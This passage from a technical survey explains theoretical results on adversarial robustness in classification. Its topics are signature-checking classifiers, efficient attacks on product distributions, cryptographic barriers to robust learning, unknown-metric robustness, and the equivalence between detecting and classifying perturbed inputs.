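1. Draw an input x and its label y from the original task.
2. Generate a fresh pair of keys and sign x.
3. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code.
4. Output x, the signature and the encoded key as one string, with the label y.

The new classifier decodes the key and verifies the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns h(x). Otherwise it returns ⋆, the symbol for suspected tampering.

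One pair of keys for the whole task would be simpler, but the learner would then need the verification key on top of its labelled examples, and if a learner may receive extra information, someone could simply give it a robust classifier. Also, nobody without the signing key could draw new samples. Fresh keys for each input solve both problems, but the attacker could then try to replace the key with its own and sign whatever it likes. The code prevents this because two encoded keys differ in so many positions that an attacker within its budget cannot make the decoder return any key other than the original.

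### Why a successful attack is a forgery

Let α be the ordinary error rate of h. By Theorem 8, the new classifier's adversarial risk against efficient attackers is at most α plus a negligible term, as long as the budget does not exceed the number of flipped bits the code can correct.

If the attacker leaves x alone and changes only the signature or the key, the classifier returns h(x) or ⋆. Returning ⋆ on a changed input does not count as a win for the attacker, and h(x) is wrong only if it was wrong before the attack. If the attacker changes x to x′, the decoder still recovers the original key, so the classifier returns ⋆ unless the attacker has forged a valid signature for x′ under that key.

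An algorithm B can therefore use any attacker A to break the signature scheme. B receives a verification key, draws a labelled input x, requests a signature on x, encodes the key and passes everything to A. If A returns a different x′ with a valid signature, B submits the pair as its forgery. (B must be able to draw samples and evaluate h efficiently, because A may ask for both.) It follows that

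adversarial risk ≤ α + Pr(B forges a signature).

*Formalization of security* (2026) gives the general form of such results. They bound the attacker's winning probability in terms of a solver's success on a hard problem, and the solver's running time in terms of the attacker's. Here the forgery probability enters the bound without a multiplying factor, whereas in the earlier example with lists of ciphertexts, the bound weakened as the list got longer.

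An unlimited attacker can try every possible signature until it finds a valid one. If it can fool h by changing b bits of x, it can fool the new classifier by changing those b bits and at most ℓ more, where ℓ is the length of the signature. Garg and colleagues therefore use short signatures. Longer ones would be no easier to forge, but the unlimited attacker would need a larger budget, so the gap between the two attackers would be harder to show. Short enough signatures exist if there are functions that are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert.

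### A worked case

Suppose the inputs are black-and-white pictures of 784 pixels. The original classifier has an error rate of 0.05, and an efficient attacker who may flip 30 pixels raises it to 0.90. Let the signature have 300 bits, and let the key be encoded in 20,000 bits with a code that corrects up to 1,000 flips.

| Attacker | Budget (flipped bits) | Risk of original classifier | Risk of signature-checking classifier |
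|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Efficient | 30 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Efficient | 1,000 | at least 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 330 | at least 0.90 | at least 0.90 |

Against efficient attackers, the figure 0.05 is shorthand for 0.05 plus the negligible probability that the attacker forges a signature. With a budget of 1,000 flips, an attacker can replace the whole picture with a genuine picture of another class. The guarantee still holds, because the signature does not match the new picture and the classifier outputs ⋆.

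The drawback is that the classifier abstains very easily. If an attacker flips one pixel and keeps the old signature, the classifier almost always outputs ⋆, because an old signature that was valid for the changed image would be a forgery. Strong robustness counts each abstention as an error, so a single flip reduces the advantage to about −1/2. An accidental transmission error has the same effect. The classifier is therefore only weakly robust.

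*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines signatures that still verify after small changes to the message. With these signatures, the classifier would tolerate stray flips, but it would also pass slightly altered pictures to h, which would have to be robust to them on its own.

Theorem 8 compares two kinds of attacker against one classifier, but another classifier for the same task might ignore the signatures and resist both. To rule this out, Garg and colleagues apply their construction to a task for which every efficient learner produces a fragile classifier. Such tasks exist under cryptographic assumptions. On the signed version, every efficient learner still fails against unlimited attackers, while the signature-checking classifier still has risk α against efficient ones.

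### A version that always gives a label

A car that reads traffic signs needs a class label, so answering ⋆ is not enough. For such cases, Garg and colleagues built a second task with two equally likely classes, in which the signature determines the label. Each input contains an encoded message, an encoded verification key, and n copies of a short string. In class 1, the string is a valid signature on the message. In class 0, it is a random string that is not a valid signature. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid.

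Without an attack, this classifier makes no mistakes. To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker must spoil every copy, which takes at least n flips and exceeds the budget. To turn a 0 into a 1, it needs only one valid signature, but an efficient attacker cannot forge one. An unlimited attacker can forge one and insert it with at most ℓ flips, so it fools the classifier on all of class 0 and none of class 1. The advantage under attack is therefore almost 1/2 against efficient attackers and 0 against unlimited ones. Because the classifier always answers, it has strong robustness against efficient attackers.

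The gap would disappear if the classifier required more than half of the copies to be valid, because even an unlimited attacker would then need at least n/2 flips to change its answer, more than the budget allows. So this second construction separates the two kinds of attacker for a classifier that accepts any single valid copy, but a different classifier for the same task resists both. The construction also cannot be added to an existing task, because the label depends only on whether the signature is valid.

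### From robustness back to hardness

Both constructions assume that some computational problem is hard, and Theorem 18 shows that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a learner's adversarial risk is at most α against efficient attackers and at least β against unlimited ones, where β exceeds α by a non-negligible amount. Suppose also that an efficient algorithm can draw samples and check distances. Then NP, the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check, contains problems that are hard on average. More precisely, an efficient algorithm can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but efficient algorithms find one with only negligible probability.

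The proof turns the search for an attack into the problem of solving a formula. The generator trains a classifier h, draws a labelled input (x, y), and writes a formula whose solutions are exactly the inputs x′ within the perturbation budget to which h gives a wrong label other than ⋆. With the numbers from the worked case, at least 90% of these formulas have a solution, but an efficient algorithm solves only about 5%.

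The generator can widen this gap by bundling 100 independent formulas and requiring solutions to at least 48. About 90 of the 100 are solvable, so almost every bundle has an answer. An efficient algorithm solves 5 per bundle on average, so it can reach 48 in at most about 10% of bundles. If the generator then requires answers to many bundles at once, the algorithm's success probability becomes negligible by a standard amplification theorem.

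If all problems in NP were easy on average, efficient attackers would therefore do about as well as unlimited ones wherever the theorem's conditions hold. The converse does not establish the assumption behind the constructions, which use signatures and so require one-way functions. One-way functions let someone create a puzzle together with its solution, but the generator in this proof produces puzzles without also producing their solutions. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness also yields one-way functions.

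### Proving a break

Computational robustness is falsifiable, so an attacker can demonstrate a break by playing the security game repeatedly. Suppose the claimed risk is 0.05. If the claim is true, an attacker will win at most about 25 of 500 games on average, and is very unlikely to win more than 40. An attacker that wins 10% of its games can expect about 50 wins.

These games require fresh labelled inputs. Garg and colleagues note that a large enough pool of labelled data is enough if no efficient sampler exists.

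A claim that has held up in many such games is still unproven. But the reduction gives more reason to trust the signature-checking classifier, because any attack that broke it would also break a signature scheme that cryptographers can study separately.

### Efficient attacks on product distributions

A year earlier, in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) had reached a negative answer for a different class of inputs, those from product distributions, in which every coordinate is drawn independently. Uniformly random bits are the simplest case. With Hamming distance as the metric, concentration of measure already shows that small perturbations into the error region exist. They proved that an attacker can also find these perturbations in polynomial time if it can query the classifier and the true labels and draw fresh samples.

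The attacker goes through the input from the first position to the last. At each position, it completes the rest of the input at random many times to estimate the probability that the finished input will be misclassified. If some value for the current position raises this probability by at least about 1/√n, the attacker uses that value. If the actual value lowers the probability by that much, the attacker replaces it with a better one. Otherwise it leaves the position unchanged.

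For example, suppose a classifier errs only when the first two bits are both 1, which happens with probability 1/4. Setting the first bit to 1 raises the probability of an error to 1/2, and setting it to 0 lowers it to zero, so the attacker sets the first bit to 1 and then does the same with the second.

Random completions work because the coordinates are independent. Whatever the attacker has chosen so far, the remaining positions follow the same distribution as before. To raise the error rate from μ to ρ, the attack changes on average at most

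(2/μ)·√(n·ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

positions. For small error rates, this bound can exceed n and become useless. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, improved the attack by comparing probabilities by their ratio instead of their difference. If the attacker knew the probabilities exactly, their analysis would give an average of at most √(2n·ln(1/μ)) changes to make every input misclassified. A real attacker has to estimate the probabilities and gives up when they become too small, but the number of changes stays within a constant factor of what an unlimited attacker needs in the worst case.

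The next table compares these bounds for uniformly random bits and an initial error rate of 0.05. The second column applies the earlier concentration limit.

| Bits | Flips that suffice for an unlimited attacker to reach 0.90 | Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's bound for 0.90 | Etesami and colleagues' bound with exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 146 | 6,923 | 245 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,463 | 69,233 | 2,448 |

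For a 10,000-bit input, the 2018 bound allows the attacker to change more than two thirds of the bits, so we can infer little from it about small perturbations. Under the later bound, computational hardness hardly helps the defender.

These attacks do not break the signature-checking classifier, because its inputs do not have independent coordinates. The signature depends on both the picture and the key, so if the attacker alters the picture and fills in the signature at random, the result is almost certainly invalid. Etesami and colleagues extend their method to sequences in which each position depends on earlier ones, but a change at one position then affects how all later positions are drawn. A few interventions may therefore produce an input far from the original.

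They also proved a version for Gaussian inputs under the Manhattan distance, but they state that these results do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so photographs do not follow a product distribution.

### Natural tasks

The obvious objection to Garg and colleagues is that they designed the task to fit the proof, since it relies on signatures that natural inputs such as photographs don't have. They concede that one might call the example ad hoc. They reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robust classification, and that a single example is enough to prove it. They add that there are exponentially many ways to alter a high-dimensional input, so a similar gap between computational and information-theoretic robustness could exist in more natural tasks. They also suggest developing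 certificates that hold only against efficient attackers, which might prove larger radii for existing defences. The first open question in their conclusion is whether image classification can have computational robustness beyond its information-theoretic robustness.

Attaching signatures to real photographs would not be enough. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) describes the defence as requiring attackers to provide a valid signature for their inputs. In Construction 7, anyone can do this by generating new keys and signing an altered picture. Only the Hamming budget, which limits how many bits an attacker may change, prevents this, because the new key differs from the old one in too many bits. A spammer has no reason to respect that limit. A practical system would have to accept keys only from trusted sources, such as particular cameras. That would protect against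 changes made after the camera signs a picture, but not against changes to the scene itself, such as a sticker on a traffic sign.

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* tried to prove the security of ordinary image classifiers. It proves that, for an attacker limited to one round of adaptive queries, the error rate under attack approaches twice the ordinary error rate as the number of classes grows. An error rate of 5% would become about 10%. The proof depends on a new assumption, which the paper supports with experiments on CIFAR-10 but which has not had the long scrutiny that standard signature schemes have had. The paper also excludes attacks that make tens of thousands of adaptive queries.

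Computationally hard problems occur in ordinary machine-learning components. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) discusses random Gaussian matrices, which compress data while roughly preserving distances. It cites earlier work showing that, for integer inputs of bounded size, finding two inputs with almost the same compressed form is intractable. The hardness comes from lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. But an attacker only needs to make the classifier output a wrong label, and may be able to do that without finding such a pair.

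Computational hardness can also help the attacker. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, describe a task in which each input consists of a public key, a bit, and an encryption of that bit. The label is the bit, so the task is trivial to learn. An attacker can replace the unencrypted bit with a random one. The true label is still the encrypted bit, which an efficient defender cannot read, so the defender can do no better than guess and cannot tell the altered input from a genuine one.

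For classification in general, they limit both sides and measure computing power by circuit size. The attacker may submit any input, without a perturbation budget, and the defender may flag suspicious ones. They prove that every task that sufficiently small circuits can learn has at least one of the following:

- a single attack of size about S that works against every defender much smaller than √S;
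- a single defence of size about S that works against every attacker much smaller than √S.

The guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, the attack makes every such defender wrong on at least 21% of inputs, while the defender flags attacked and natural inputs at rates that differ by at most 0.02. The defence either keeps the error below 54% or flags attacked and natural inputs at rates that differ by at least 0.001. The proof does not determine whether the attack or the defence exists for image classification.

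## Proofs that robust learning can be infeasible

Even when a robust classifier exists, a defender can fail to find it from examples in a feasible amount of time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, suggested that this may be why real classifiers are so easy to fool. They proved that, for a broad set of tasks, relatively few training examples are enough to find a robust classifier if one exists, although the search may take exponential time. They also constructed a task that a simple linear classifier solves when there is no attack, but for which no algorithm in the statistical query model can efficiently learn a robust classifier. (Algorithms in this model get only estimates of averages over the data, not individual examples.) Later proofs apply to every efficient learning algorithm, but rely on cryptographic assumptions.

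### A bit that gives the label away

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan) gives a simple version based on a pseudorandom function. This is a function F, selected by a secret key, that turns a string x into a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute F quickly, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell its outputs from coin flips, even after seeing the outputs for many strings of its choosing. Such functions exist if one-way functions do.

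A sample of class b comes about in four steps:

1. Choose a random string x.
2. Let c be F(x) if b is 0, and the opposite bit if b is 1.
3. Encode x and c together with an error-correcting code.
4. Put b itself in front of the encoding.

The sample therefore contains its class twice, openly in the first bit and hidden in the relation between x and c. Suppose the encoding has 8,000 bits and the code corrects up to 1,000 flips, which is also the most the adversary can make.

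| Classifier | Advantage without attack | Advantage under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the first bit | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Knows the key, decodes x and c, and compares c with F(x) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any classifier an efficient algorithm can learn from samples | up to 0.5 | at most negligible |

Ordinary learning is trivial because the first bit equals the label. Flipping that bit makes the resulting classifier wrong every time. But a classifier that outputs the opposite of the first bit would defeat an adversary that always flips it, so the proof uses an adversary that sets the first bit to 0 in every sample. This removes the open copy of the label while changing at most one bit, and it works even against a learner designed for this adversary.

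To see why, suppose some learner still reached an accuracy of 1/2 + δ under this attack. An algorithm B could then use it to tell F from a truly random function. B can query an unknown function that is one of the two. It draws random strings and classes, queries the function on the strings, and builds labelled training samples from the results. B trains the learner on these samples, then picks a new string x and a random bit c, encodes them, puts a 0 in front and passes the result to the trained classifier. If the classifier outputs 0, B predicts that the function's value at x is c. Otherwise, it predicts 1 − c.

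B predicts the pseudorandom function correctly with probability 1/2 + δ, but a truly random function with probability only 1/2, because the value at a new string is independent of everything B has seen. B can check its prediction with one more query, so it distinguishes the two functions with advantage δ, which must be negligible.

If one-way functions exist, no general method can robustly learn every task that has an efficient robust classifier. The label bit is an extreme case of a feature that predicts the class well but is easy for the adversary to change, like the hundred weak features in the earlier Gaussian example.

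### Other hard problems in place of the function

The first proof based on a cryptographic assumption used a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) made one class from the generator's outputs and the other from truly random strings, and added the label bit to each string. Their generator has a trapdoor that lets anyone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number recognise its outputs. They concluded that an efficient classifier with these factors could tolerate changes comparable in size to the inputs.

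Degwekar and colleagues dispute that the classifier is efficient. The factors help it recognise an unaltered output, but if the adversary has changed some bits, it has to try every possible correction. For a string of 10,000 bits, there are about 1.7 × 10¹¹ ways to alter three bits and 2.7 × 10³³ ways to alter ten. The search is feasible only for a small fixed number of changes, and whether a faster method exists depends on open problems in number theory. Adding an error-correcting code to the construction fixes this problem.

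In all these tasks, someone with the key or the trapdoor can classify robustly. If we replace F with a fixed function that is hard to compute on average, no robust classifier is efficient, even with complete knowledge of the task. But sampling also becomes hard, because the sampler has to compute the same function. Degwekar and colleagues keep sampling easy by using a one-way permutation, a one-to-one scrambling of strings that is easy to compute but hard to undo. The sampler chooses a string z and encodes its scrambled form together with a bit that depends on z. The sampler already has z, but a classifier would have to recover it.

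One of their constructions needs no label bit. It uses a random linear code, a set of bit strings in which the bitwise sum of any two members is also a member. Class 0 consists of random members, and class 1 of random members with every bit flipped. Given enough samples, the learner can use linear algebra to recover the code, classify every unperturbed sample and even generate new ones. But once the adversary adds random noise, telling the classes apart amounts to learning parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and use in encryption schemes.

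If the adversary flips about 0.1·√m bits of an m-bit string, someone who generated the code together with a trapdoor can still classify it. With 0.1·m flips, no efficient classifier exists at all, under a somewhat stronger assumption. Degwekar and colleagues find this task more natural than the one with the label bit, though they admit this is subjective. The learner here also knows everything about the genuine samples, so the difficulty comes only from the noise, whereas in the label-bit task the relation between x and c was unlearnable even before any attack.

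Gourdeau and colleagues need an even weaker assumption, that some problem is hard to learn in the ordinary PAC sense. They repeat each bit of an input 2k + 1 times, where k is the number of bits the adversary can flip, and add the label at the end. With k = 5, a 100-bit input becomes 1,101 bits long. The adversary can flip the label bit but cannot change the majority in any block of 11 copies. A robust classifier must therefore be right whatever the last bit is, so we could put a random bit there and use the classifier to solve the original hard problem. The result holds under both the corrupted-instance and the error-region conditions, because no permitted change alters the true label.

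### When failure to learn yields cryptography

These constructions use cryptography to build tasks that are hard to learn robustly. Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse, that one-way functions exist if some task meets two conditions. First, the task has a robust classifier that is right on at least 90% of each class under any perturbation within the adversary's budget. Second, a single efficient perturbation adversary keeps every efficiently learned classifier at or below 60% accuracy.

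The proof applies this adversary to both classes and compares the two resulting distributions. The robust classifier outputs 1 with probability at least 0.9 on perturbed samples of class 1 and at most 0.1 on those of class 0, so the total variation distance between the distributions is at least 0.8. An efficient algorithm identifies the class correctly at most 60% of the time, so its distinguishing advantage is at most 0.2. By a known theorem, two efficiently samplable distributions with such a gap between total variation distance and efficient distinguishing advantage yield a one-way function, from which cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions and secret-key encryption.

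Some tasks would even yield a form of public-key encryption. To encrypt a bit, the sender draws a sample whose label is that bit and perturbs it. The receiver decrypts it with the robust classifier. The sender must be able to draw new samples, which nobody can do in the label-bit task without the key. The receiver must also be able to generate the task together with its robust classifier, which no one can do for a natural task such as recognising animals in photographs.

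Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, since either we can learn robust classifiers efficiently or we gain new cryptography. They would be very surprised to get public-key encryption, or even one-way functions, out of image classification, so they suggest, optimistically, that robust classifiers for natural tasks can be learned efficiently and researchers just haven't found out how yet.

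The theorem supports this reading only weakly. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so deriving them from photographs would be surprising but wouldn't contradict anything. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks tailored to one trained network, which are the usual kind against image classifiers. For any time limit T, Degwekar and colleagues can combine such attacks into a single adversary that defeats every classifier running within T, but this adversary may need much longer than T to run, in which case the proof fails. Years of failed attempts to train robust image classifiers therefore neither prove that the task is infeasible nor give us a one-way function.

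### How many examples robust learning takes

Learning can also fail because the examples contain too little information, regardless of computing power. Gourdeau and colleagues studied this problem under the error-region condition, which requires the classifier's prediction on an altered input to match that input's true label.

In their simplest example, the true rule labels an input by either its first bit or its second, and the two bits are equal in every genuine input. A learner cannot tell from any number of examples which rule is true, but this makes no difference without an attack. If the adversary flips one of the two bits, the rules give different labels, so any answer the classifier gives for the altered input is wrong under one of them. If the true rule is chosen by a fair coin, every learner has an average adversarial risk of at least 1/2, although its ordinary error rate may be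 zero.

They extend this to a general theorem about inputs made of bits. If the distribution can be anything and the adversary can flip a single bit, a polynomial number of examples is enough for robust learning only if the class of possible rules is trivial, meaning that it contains at most two rules and these disagree on every input. The adversary moves inputs to places where training examples are rare or absent, and the learner cannot know the true labels there.

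The problem also occurs with uniformly random bits, not only with contrived distributions. Suppose inputs have 1,000 bits, and consider two conjunctions, each of which requires a different set of 40 bits to be 1. A random input satisfies a given conjunction with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. In a million examples, the chance that even one has label 1 under either rule is about two in a million, so the training data almost certainly look the same for both rules. Without an attack, a classifier that always answers 0 is almost perfect.

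An adversary with 20 flips changes this, because at least half of all inputs already have 20 or more ones among the 40 bits of the second conjunction, and the adversary can set the rest of those 40 bits to 1. The second conjunction then gives label 1, while the first almost always still gives 0. The two conjunctions therefore disagree on an altered version of about half of all inputs, so any classifier's risk, averaged over the two, is at least about 1/4.

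With only ten flips, always answering 0 would be fine in this example, because only 0.1% of random inputs have ten or fewer zeros among the 40 relevant bits. If the true conjunction has only ten bits, the adversary can often satisfy it, but then about one example in a thousand has label 1. Each example with label 1 rules out every bit that is 0 in it, so a few tens of thousands of examples identify the conjunction exactly. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that conjunctions over n-bit inputs are robustly learnable from polynomially many examples if the adversary's budget of flips grows no faster than log n, but not if it grows faster.

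This limit applies to learners that receive random examples. A learner that can ask for the label of any input could identify the conjunction with 1,000 questions, by starting with 1,000 ones and setting one bit at a time to 0.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust PAC learning needs no more examples than ordinary PAC learning, up to constant factors, for every distribution and every set of permitted perturbations. This seems to contradict the previous result. The two results must define success differently, because the example with two equal bits rules out any such theorem under the error-region condition. The example is consistent with the theorem under the corrupted-instance condition. An adversary with one flip can turn inputs beginning with 00 and 11 into the same input beginning with 01, so no classifier has any advantage under attack.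 A learner that only has to match the best available classifier can then guess.

The 2026 theorem concerns the number of examples needed, not computing time, so it is compatible with the cryptographic results. In the label-bit task, a modest number of examples determines the key, but no efficient algorithm can find it.

### Three keys and an unknown metric

In all of these proofs, the learner knows the metric during training. Döttling and colleagues consider a learner that knows only a family of possible metrics, from which the adversary chooses one after training. They prove that a task can have a small robust classifier for each metric in the family but no small classifier that is robust when the adversary chooses the metric.

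They start from the earlier task with lists of three ciphertexts, each encrypting the class under its own key. Here the learner receives all three secret keys, but they are so long that the model can store only one. The adversary may replace one ciphertext, and the metric determines which one.

If the learner knows that the metric protects positions 1 and 2, it stores key 1. The classifier decrypts the first ciphertext and is always right. If the learner doesn't know the metric, it has to commit to one key anyway. The adversary then chooses a metric that leaves that key's position unprotected and replaces the ciphertext there with an encryption of the wrong class. The other two ciphertexts still encrypt the right class, but the classifier cannot decrypt them, so its advantage is −1/2. With only three positions, the adversary can find by trial and error which one the classifier decrypts.

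A model large enough to store all three keys could decrypt everything and take a majority vote, which would be correct under every metric in the family. The theorem therefore needs a limit on the model's size. Without this limit, a learner could even store all its training data and wait to train until the metric is known.

### Weighted metrics and incompressible keys

The full construction has n ciphertexts and uses weighted Hamming metrics. Each position i has a weight wᵢ, and the distance between two samples is the sum of the weights of the positions where they differ. The adversary must keep this distance below 1. A protected position has weight 1, so the adversary cannot change it. Every other position has weight 1/n, so the adversary may change all of these at once. For example, with seven positions, four of them protected, changing the other three gives a distance of 3/7. Each metric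 in the family protects more than half of the positions, so a majority vote with all the keys is always right.

In a badly designed scheme, even if the keys are too long for the model to store, a short part of a key might be enough to decrypt, or at least to guess better than chance. Döttling and colleagues therefore define a property called key-knowledge security. Suppose someone who has seen the whole secret key writes down a hint, and an efficient algorithm uses the hint to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 with non-negligible advantage. Then another efficient algorithm, the extractor, must be able to recover the whole key from the hint.

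The secret keys are random strings of length ℓ, which cannot be compressed, so a model that lets a classifier read ten of the positions must have size about 10·ℓ or more. The public keys and ciphertexts stay short, so the samples are small and the adversary can produce encryptions with little computation. Döttling and colleagues build such a scheme from standard assumptions. Roughly, the public key contains a short fingerprint of a long random string, and only someone who knows the whole string can decrypt.

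### Finding the positions a classifier relies on

With thousands of positions, the adversary can no longer try every combination. Instead it finds out which keys the model contains by querying the classifier. It uses the public keys to make samples of its own, in which some ciphertexts encrypt the wrong bit, and goes through the positions one by one:

1. Estimate the classifier's accuracy on samples with all the wrong bits introduced so far.
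2. Estimate it again with the current position also encrypting the wrong bit.
3. If the accuracy barely changes, leave the wrong bit in place and go on.
4. If it changes noticeably, restore the right bit and record the position as sensitive.

For example, suppose there are seven positions and the classifier takes a majority vote over the first three, whose keys it knows.

| Position tested | Wrong bits already in place | Accuracy with this one added | Result |
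|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | stays wrong |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | sensitive, restored |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | sensitive, restored |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | stays wrong |
| 5 | 1, 4 | 1 | stays wrong |
| 6 | 1, 4, 5 | 1 | stays wrong |
| 7 | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | stays wrong |

If the adversary tested each position separately, it would find nothing, because a single wrong bit never changes the majority. If it leaves the wrong bits in place, they accumulate until one more can change the majority. Cryptographers call this kind of proof a hybrid argument because it moves from one distribution to another through a series of mixtures, each differing from the previous one in a single position.

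After the last step, the classifier still gives the original answer although only positions 2 and 3 encrypt the right bit. The adversary now takes a genuine sample, replaces the ciphertexts at these two positions with encryptions of the wrong class, and chooses a metric that protects positions 4 to 7. The classifier decrypts one right bit and two wrong ones and is wrong every time. (The listing in the paper's appendix replaces the ciphertexts at the insensitive positions instead, which the chosen metric forbids. The outline in the main text has it the right way round.)

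The attack requires a metric that leaves all sensitive positions unprotected, and the limit on the model's size ensures that such a metric exists. If a change at some position affects the classifier's output, we can use the classifier to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 under that position's key, and the extractor can then recover the key from the model. A model smaller than the combined length of n/2 keys therefore has fewer than n/2 sensitive positions.

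A classifier labels altered samples of one class almost exactly as it labels genuine samples of the other, so an advantage of ε before the attack becomes about −ε afterwards, and the classifier lacks even weak robustness.

The attack is efficient only asymptotically. Let δ be the error allowed in each accuracy estimate. The proof treats differences below 3δ as no change, so the true accuracy may drift by up to 5δ at each position. (The paper gives a total drift of n·δ, but the steps in its proof add up to 5n·δ.) With 10,000 positions and a total drift of at most 0.1, δ must be 2 × 10⁻⁶. The paper uses λ/δ² samples per estimate, so with a security parameter λ of 1,000, the adversary makes about 5 × 10¹⁸ queries. These sample sizes are very cautious, but a far less cautious version would still need an enormous number of queries.

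### Sizes and slips in the theorem

Döttling and colleagues illustrate the theorem with n = 10⁴ positions, λ = 10³ and keys of size ℓ = 10¹⁰. They set the size limit at n/4 keys and conclude that no classifier smaller than 2.5 × 10¹² is robust against a metric chosen after training. That figure is ten times too small, because n/4 = 2,500 keys of size 10¹⁰ take up 2.5 × 10¹³. The formal theorem allows n/2 keys, which doubles the limit.

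| Object | Size in bits | Approximate storage |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 10⁷ | 1.25 megabytes |
| Model with one key, robust for one known metric | 10¹⁰ | 1.25 gigabytes |
| Limit at n/4 keys, as printed | 2.5 × 10¹² | 0.3 terabytes |
| Limit at n/4 keys, recalculated | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 3 terabytes |
| Limit at n/2 keys | 5 × 10¹³ | 6 terabytes |
| Model with all keys, robust for every metric in the family | 10¹⁴ | 12.5 terabytes |

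Theorem 5, the formal statement, contains another slip. It assumes a classifier whose advantage is at least 1/2 + ε, but advantage as the paper defines it can never exceed 1/2, so the theorem as written applies to no classifier. The condition must refer to the success probability, which means an advantage of at least ε.

The theorem does not limit larger models, and a model with all the keys is robust for every metric in the family. Döttling and colleagues conclude that robustness under an uncertain metric requires storing essentially the entire training data. This is accurate for the simplified setting, in which the learner receives the keys directly, but not for the version where it learns from samples. There, each sample also contains a small share of the keys, and the learner needs about 10¹¹ samples, which take up 10¹⁸ bits, to reconstruct them all. The model with every key is 10,000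 times smaller than this training data.

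## Proofs about detecting perturbed inputs

A defender who cannot learn a robust classifier may try to detect perturbed inputs and refuse to label them. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, detecting perturbed inputs is about as hard as classifying them correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to work out the original class.

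### A detector's advantage and the base rate

A detector's advantage is its flagging rate on perturbed inputs minus its flagging rate on natural ones. A detector that flags 95% of perturbed inputs and 5% of natural ones has an advantage of 0.90. Advantage measures performance in a game where both kinds of input are equally frequent. In use, perturbed inputs may be rare enough that most flags are false alarms.

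Suppose 1,000 out of a million inputs are perturbed. The first row below shows this detector, and the other two show detectors with fewer false alarms.

| Rate on perturbed inputs | Rate on natural inputs | Advantage | Perturbed inputs flagged | Natural inputs flagged | Share of flagged inputs that are perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.949 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
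| 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 | 500 | 100 | 83% |

The last detector has the smallest advantage and misses half the attacks, but checking its flags by hand would waste the least time.

The advantage also depends on which perturbations the adversary uses. If the adversary knows the detector, it can look for perturbations that the detector misses. A proof of robust detection must therefore cover every perturbation within the budget.

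### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr studies classifiers that can reject an input instead of labelling it, and calls them detectors. A detector is robust at distance r on a natural input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within r of x. Garg and colleagues use the same condition to decide who wins their game, but Tramèr's adversary has unlimited computing power.

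In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, no classifier can do better than guessing against an adversary with a budget of 1. A detector can do better by answering 1 above 0.5, answering 0 below −0.5, and rejecting everything in between. A sample of class 1 lies above 0.5 with probability 0.691. The adversary cannot push a sample that starts above 0.5 below −0.5, so at worst the detector rejects it. The detector is therefore robust at distance 1 on 69.1% of inputs, but it rejects 24% of natural inputs and mislabels 7% of them.

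Theorem 4 in Tramèr's paper turns any detector for distance r into a classifier for distance r/2. Given a possibly perturbed input, the classifier proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search all points within r/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, output a random label.

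Suppose the detector is robust at distance r on a natural input x, and the adversary moves x by at most r/2. If the detector accepts the perturbed input, its label is correct. If the detector rejects it, the search must succeed, because x is within r/2 of the perturbed input and the detector accepts x. Any point the search finds is at most r/2 from the perturbed input, and so at most r from x. Since the detector is robust on x at distance r, the label it gives that point is correct. The new classifier's adversarial risk at distance r/2 is therefore no higher than the detector's failure rate at distance r.

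In the Gaussian example, the search radius is 0.5. For an input of 0.2, the search covers −0.3 to 0.7, where the detector accepts only the points above 0.5, so the answer is 1. For −0.2, the answer is 0. The construction therefore gives a classifier with its threshold at 0 and 69.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.5.

Tramèr compares the search to decoding an error-correcting code. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can correct only one flip in a block but can detect up to two, since changing 000 into 111 takes three.

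The proof uses only the triangle inequality (two steps of length r/2 never lead further than r), so it works for any metric. Tramèr notes that the proof does not cover stickers and other patches on an image. Researchers usually measure these by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, and this measure does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

### From a classifier to a detector

Theorem 5 goes in the opposite direction, building a detector from a classifier that is robust at distance r/2. The detector rejects an input if any point within r/2 of it receives a different label. Suppose the adversary moves x by a distance r. The midpoint between x and the perturbed input is within r/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. The midpoint is also within r/2 of the perturbed input, so if the perturbed input has a wrong label, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the input.

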